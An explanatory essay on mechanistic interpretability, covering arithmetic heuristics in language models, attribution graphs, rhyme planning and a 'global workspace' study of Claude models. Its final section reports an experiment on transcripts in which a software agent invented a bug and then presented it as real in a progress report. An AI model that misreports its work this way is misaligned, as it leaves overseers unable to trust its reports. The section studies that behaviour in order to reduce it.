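In a compiled network, each quantity in the program has its own place. Training often spreads a quantity over many units and uses each unit for several purposes, so a method for explaining networks might work well on compiled networks and badly on trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by training networks to follow a chosen procedure. They swapped internal values between two runs of a network and adjusted the weights until the output changed as the procedure required. They also trained the remaining parts to have no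 effect on the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the researchers still know which procedure the network follows.

Méloux and colleagues' results make such tests harder to score, because a network built to follow one program may also fit others. An answer that differs from the answer key therefore isn't necessarily false. Success on these tests is still useful evidence, since a method that can't find a procedure built into a network is unlikely to find one that arose in training.

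### Turning networks back into code

The reverse of compiling is turning a trained network into a program. One trivial way is to print the 432-weight network as a list of multiplications and additions, but this would not help anyone understand it better. It is also easy to write a program that gives the right answers without following the network's procedure. The line `(a + b) % 113` agrees with a perfect modular-addition network on all 12,769 pairs, but it does not represent numbers as points on circles, as the network does.

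A useful conversion of a network into rules has to follow the network's own steps and be simpler than its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes attempts from the 1990s by Giles, Omlin and their colleagues, who worked with recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. They sorted the networks' internal values into a small number of states. Suppose a network reads 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is odd. As it reads 1, 0, 1, a hidden unit might take the values 0.97, 0.95 and 0.04. If the unit's values are always close to 0 or 1, a researcher can treat them as two states, "even" and "odd". The whole network then reduces to the rule that the state changes after a 1 and stays the same after a 0.

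Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, automated a similar process. Their program looks for whole numbers encoded in a recurrent network's internal values, works out how they change at each step, and searches for a short formula that produces the same changes. It then writes the result as Python code. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks.

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman and colleagues (2023) restricted a transformer during training so that they could always convert it into Python afterwards. The conversion is exact, but the restrictions limit what the network can learn. The program's variables also lack meaningful names, so a reader still has to work out what each one stands for.

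Rounding can also hide errors. In the odd-and-even example, the hidden value might drift with each item, from 0.97 to 0.95 to 0.93, until after a few dozen items it is closer to 0 than to 1 and the network gives the wrong answer. The two-state program would still give the right answer, which makes it better at the task but a worse explanation of the network, because it would not reproduce the network's failures on long inputs.

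## What mechanisms found in large language models show about intelligence

Nobody has turned a large language model into a readable program, even one with a few hidden errors. But researchers have traced parts of how these models add two numbers, finish a rhyme or combine two facts. ELIZA lost most of its credit for intelligence when people read its script, whereas the engineers' account of Deep Blue supported the claim that it had seen a fork coming. Some findings about language models weaken the case for calling them intelligent and others strengthen it, sometimes on the same task.

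### A bag of rules for arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general method or from memory. They gave short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" to four models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had received extra training in arithmetic.

To find the parts that matter, the researchers ran a model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced the values in one part with those it had produced for another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model's answer shifted from 158 towards 38, that part was important. They then replaced everything except the important parts of Llama3-8B with average values. The model still had 96 per cent of its performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer. About 200 units (1.5 per cent) in each layer of the second half of the network were enough to get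 the sums right.

Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. It takes several units together to determine the answer. Suppose one unit raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those of answers ending in 8, and a third raises those of answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 is in all three groups, while 148 and 168 are each in two.

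Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the important units into rule types of this kind. When they switched off all the units of one type, accuracy on the sums that rule covered fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell less. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

Given this finding, the models deserve less credit for their correct answers than they seemed to. Levesque's pamphlet works for numbers of any length, but a unit that favours answers from 150 to 180 doesn't help with thirty-digit numbers. Still, one rule can cover thousands of sums, so the bag of rules isn't a lookup table either. The models may work this way partly because of how they receive numbers. Llama3-8B receives every number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it would have to split a number into digits before it could carry. Nikankin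 and colleagues note that a model that receives one digit at a time might work differently.

### How researchers make an attribution graph

A list of rules doesn't show how one rule affects another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to draw these connections, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both teams work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

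Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. The method therefore starts by replacing the units with something easier to label:

1. Researchers train a second network to imitate what the model's ordinary units do. Its parts, called features, are far more numerous, up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the training penalizes it for using many at once. On average, about 235 are active for each word or piece of a word.
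2. They label features by reading passages in which each one is active. One might respond to Texas, and another to numbers ending in 6.
3. They run a prompt through both networks and add a correction wherever the imitation falls short, so that the outputs match exactly. Nobody can interpret the corrections.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying the feature's strength by the weight of the connection. A feature with a strength of 2 and a weight of 3 contributes 6. If another feature contributes −2, the later one receives 4.
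5. They remove the features that hardly affect the output, and group similar ones by hand.

The resulting diagram, an attribution graph, describes one output for one prompt. It is only a hypothesis about the original model, since the imitation might produce the same output in a different way, so researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening groups of features in the original model.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In Lindsey and colleagues' graph of this computation, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't explain that result, though the graph did contain such a link alongside the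 route through Texas.

### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" also has parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer and ends in a feature for sums near 92. Another deals only with the last digits. In that route, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for answers ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95.

This method works if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 92 gives 95, the closest number ending in 5, but an estimate of 89 would give 85. If the model had only these two routes, its wrong answers would usually be off by exactly ten. The full graph also contains estimates of intermediate precision, so the real pattern of mistakes may be less regular.

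The interventions mostly fitted the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

When asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer exchange showed the same routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums by a separate process. A model's account of how it works is therefore poor evidence of how it does work, and Grzankowski and colleagues made a similar argument about models' reports of experience. A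 poor explanation doesn't show that the model can't add, just as the poor explanations Clancey got from physicians didn't show that they couldn't diagnose.

Ameisen and colleagues think their results broadly agree with the "bag of heuristics" account, but they prefer the term "Graph of Heuristics" because simple rules feed into more precise ones. They agree with Nikankin and colleagues that the models don't follow the schoolbook procedure.

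The Anthropic team also found evidence that strengthens the case for intelligence. The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 to a 9, the model predicted 1998. The prompt contained no request to add, so a store of answers to arithmetic questions would be no use unless something recognized that the citation called for a sum. Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know how the model does this.

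### Planning a rhyme or a move

Claude 3.5 Haiku produces one word at a time, but it can represent possible rhymes for a couplet before it starts the second line. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The "rabbit" features also raised the probability of the word "like", which leads up to a comparison. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the end of the second line and only then find a word that rhymes.

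When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". They then activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about boxes of books, for instance, activating "green" produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may improvise in the others, or the imitation network may lack features for some of the words.

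This planning is modest compared with minimax, because the model considers only a few endings and has no opponent. It is still good evidence against the argument that a system trained to predict the next word cannot prepare for a later one. The researchers did not initially expect to find planning, which makes it less likely that they found it only because they were looking for it.

Games allow stricter tests, since researchers can calculate the best continuation. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a learned network with a hand-written search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. By altering its internal values for individual squares, they found that its choice of the current move depended unusually heavily on the values for the square where the player's next move would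 land. They also trained a probe, a small model that reads a network's internal values, and it predicted the player's next move with 92 per cent accuracy in positions with a single best line.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. The network had learned from rewards alone, without being given a search procedure. The researchers trained probes to predict, from the network's internal values, which direction it would later push a box from each square. The predicted pushes formed a route, which the network extended and revised before it moved. By altering the internal values to represent a different route, the researchers could make the network follow it.

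The interventions in all three cases show that the information about the future affected what the system did. A probe alone could not have shown this, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. The interventions also partly answer the question, raised by the bet on a chess game, of whether a trained network looks ahead at all.

### A workspace in a language model

In July 2026, Anthropic published a study that connected such findings with global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain runs many specialized processes at once, mostly outside awareness. In this theory, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many other processes can use it, and people can then report it and reason with it.

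Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something with a similar role in Claude models. They began with the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers that the model computes at layer ℓ and position t in a text, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how fast h_final,t′ changes in response to a slight change in h_ℓ,t, and E is the average over many positions in 1,000 texts. The model's fixed output weights turn h_final,t′ into a score for every word in its vocabulary.

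Averaging across texts shows the general effect of changing an internal number, which can differ from its effect in a single text. Suppose that a small rise in one number changes the score for "spider" at a rate of 3 in one text, 1 in another and −1 in a third. The average is 1, so raising the number tends to raise the score. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of such rates. They use the term "J-space" for the patterns that a few words from the lens can describe. These patterns account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal values.

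The researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 similar prompts with a hidden step, such swaps gave the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

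The J-space is small, but it seems to have a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. In another 90 prompts, the researchers split the model's representation of the hidden concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space gave the predicted answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the rest. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

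Other tasks, such as continuing a passage in Spanish, hardly depended on the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, but it called the language French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Anthropic reports that when the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, Claude interacted normally but lost higher-order functions.

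Gurnee and colleagues claim only that this small set of representations plays several of the roles that the theory gives to the workspace in people, not that the model has the brain's architecture. The model has no obviously separate specialized processors, and information spreads through its layers in a single pass, not in loops. The researchers take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

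Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose version of global workspace theory inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say the study was still changing during their exchanges with the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

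The evidence has gaps even for the claim about function. If "France" is available to every process that might need it, one swap should change the capital, the language and the continent together. This worked for France and China. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the predicted answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words did especially badly. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may fail to capture how it represents them.

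The successful swaps are still evidence that the models had what Weizenbaum found missing in ELIZA, an unstated conclusion that the program could use to answer different questions. The swaps don't measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, because the models weren't learning a new skill.

### From mechanisms to understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models have forms of understanding. They treat understanding as seeing connections and describe three levels of it. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the different ways the same thing can appear. It understands the state of the world if it makes factual connections between concepts and tracks changes in the world. It has principled understanding if it stops relying on separate memorized facts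 and finds a mechanism that connects them.

Claude 3.5 Haiku offers an example of the conceptual kind. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found many of the same features active in all three. They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. The link from Dallas to Texas is a factual connection. The circles that a small network learned for modular addition are a clear case of a principle replacing memorized answers.

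Beckmann and Queloz also stress how different this is from human understanding. A model may use a general mechanism and a shortcut at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. So a model that uses a shortcut may still be able to reason, but finding a reasoning step doesn't show that the model relies on it everywhere. Beckmann and Queloz think it is more useful to ask how these systems work than whether they understand. Searle would still say they don't understand, because none of the three levels requires that the symbols mean anything to the model.

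Any argument from mechanisms also depends on describing the mechanism correctly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's values at each layer. The schoolbook method gives 95 for 36 + 59, so it is behaviourally faithful on that sum, but the features in the graph don't follow its steps.

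Under one definition of mechanistic interpretability, explanations must be about the network itself, refer to things that are really in it, trace how causes lead to the output, and be open to refutation. "It multiplies matrices" arguably isn't open to refutation as an explanation of why a model can add. The claim that a model plans its rhymes is more open to refutation, since the line might have ended in "rabbit" whatever the researchers suppressed.

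Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize. They also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation for researchers to aim for. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for one small network, which makes it harder to know when anyone has found the ideal one.

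### Familiar concepts in partial traces

A sceptic can reply that researchers find planning and reasoning because they label parts of a network with words like "plan" and "reason". McDermott made this complaint about programmers in 1976, and it is stronger here because nobody designed the parts that researchers are labelling. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrated the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an earlier language model from Google. The sentences that most strongly activated a unit seemed to share a clear theme, but the theme changed when the researchers took sentences from a different collection of text.

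The researchers who trace large models report similar problems. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic by patterns that people can recognize. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features even in addition, where they could later check every case. When they had only sample texts to go on, they thought that the feature for adding a 6 to a 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and found no feature that was active in all of them, although a label such as "say 'during'" would have fitted several features that were active in some.

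Interventions answer part of the objection. If "Texas" were only a convenient label for a group of features, there would be no reason to expect that replacing them with the "California" features would make the model output "Sacramento". But interventions are less precise than the labels. Researchers usually alter many features together, and often choose the layers where the effect is largest. To make a model produce a synonym instead of an opposite, they had to activate the new features at six times their usual strength. Such experiments are good evidence that a group of features matters and of roughly what it does, but weaker evidence that the label describes it exactly or that the model uses it in the same way without intervention.

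### How much the methods cover

The published examples are mostly successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The imitation network also differs measurably from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an imitation of a small 18-layer language model without corrections, it chose the same next word as the original in 50 per cent of a test set that excluded the easiest predictions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the imitation's average normalized error in reproducing the units' output was about 22 per cent. With corrections, the imitation matches the original on a given prompt, but it can still respond differently to an intervention, and the differences grow over the layers.

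Some important steps don't appear in the graphs. A transformer's attention heads select which earlier words to take information from, and the method copies these selections without explaining them. In one example, the model was asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it correctly chose B. The graph showed that it answered "B" because of a feature on the text following that letter, but left out the key step, which was how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

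### Full explanation or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether to keep seeking a complete account. Neel Nanda, who led the study of circles in modular addition, now favours partial tools for large models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that they had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to practical problems on which they could measure progress. Earlier that year, the team had reported that features from a related method did worse than a simple probe at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful request.

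Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), he and his colleagues had tried to make networks easier to explain by training language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They could isolate small circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. This made the models less capable, and the team had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

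Gurnee and colleagues provide some support for the pragmatic side, because they used their incomplete account to change a model's behaviour. If a model reasons with concepts that it is ready to express, training it to express a concept when someone interrupts should also affect what it does when nobody interrupts. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty and other principles whenever someone stopped it in the middle of a task. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which a software agent had invented a bug, and asked it for a progress report without asking it to reflect. On a scale from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the patterns for words such as "honestly" and "truth" from the J-space, the score rose to 0.22.

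A partial tool can be enough to show that a model has an ability, because one well-tested case of planning proves that the model sometimes plans. It is much less useful for showing that an ability is absent. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find dangerous reasoning would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. Likewise, someone who finds only rules of thumb behind a model's answer cannot rule out a more general method in the parts that the graph leaves out. Ruling it out would take something much closer to the full explanation that Gao wants.
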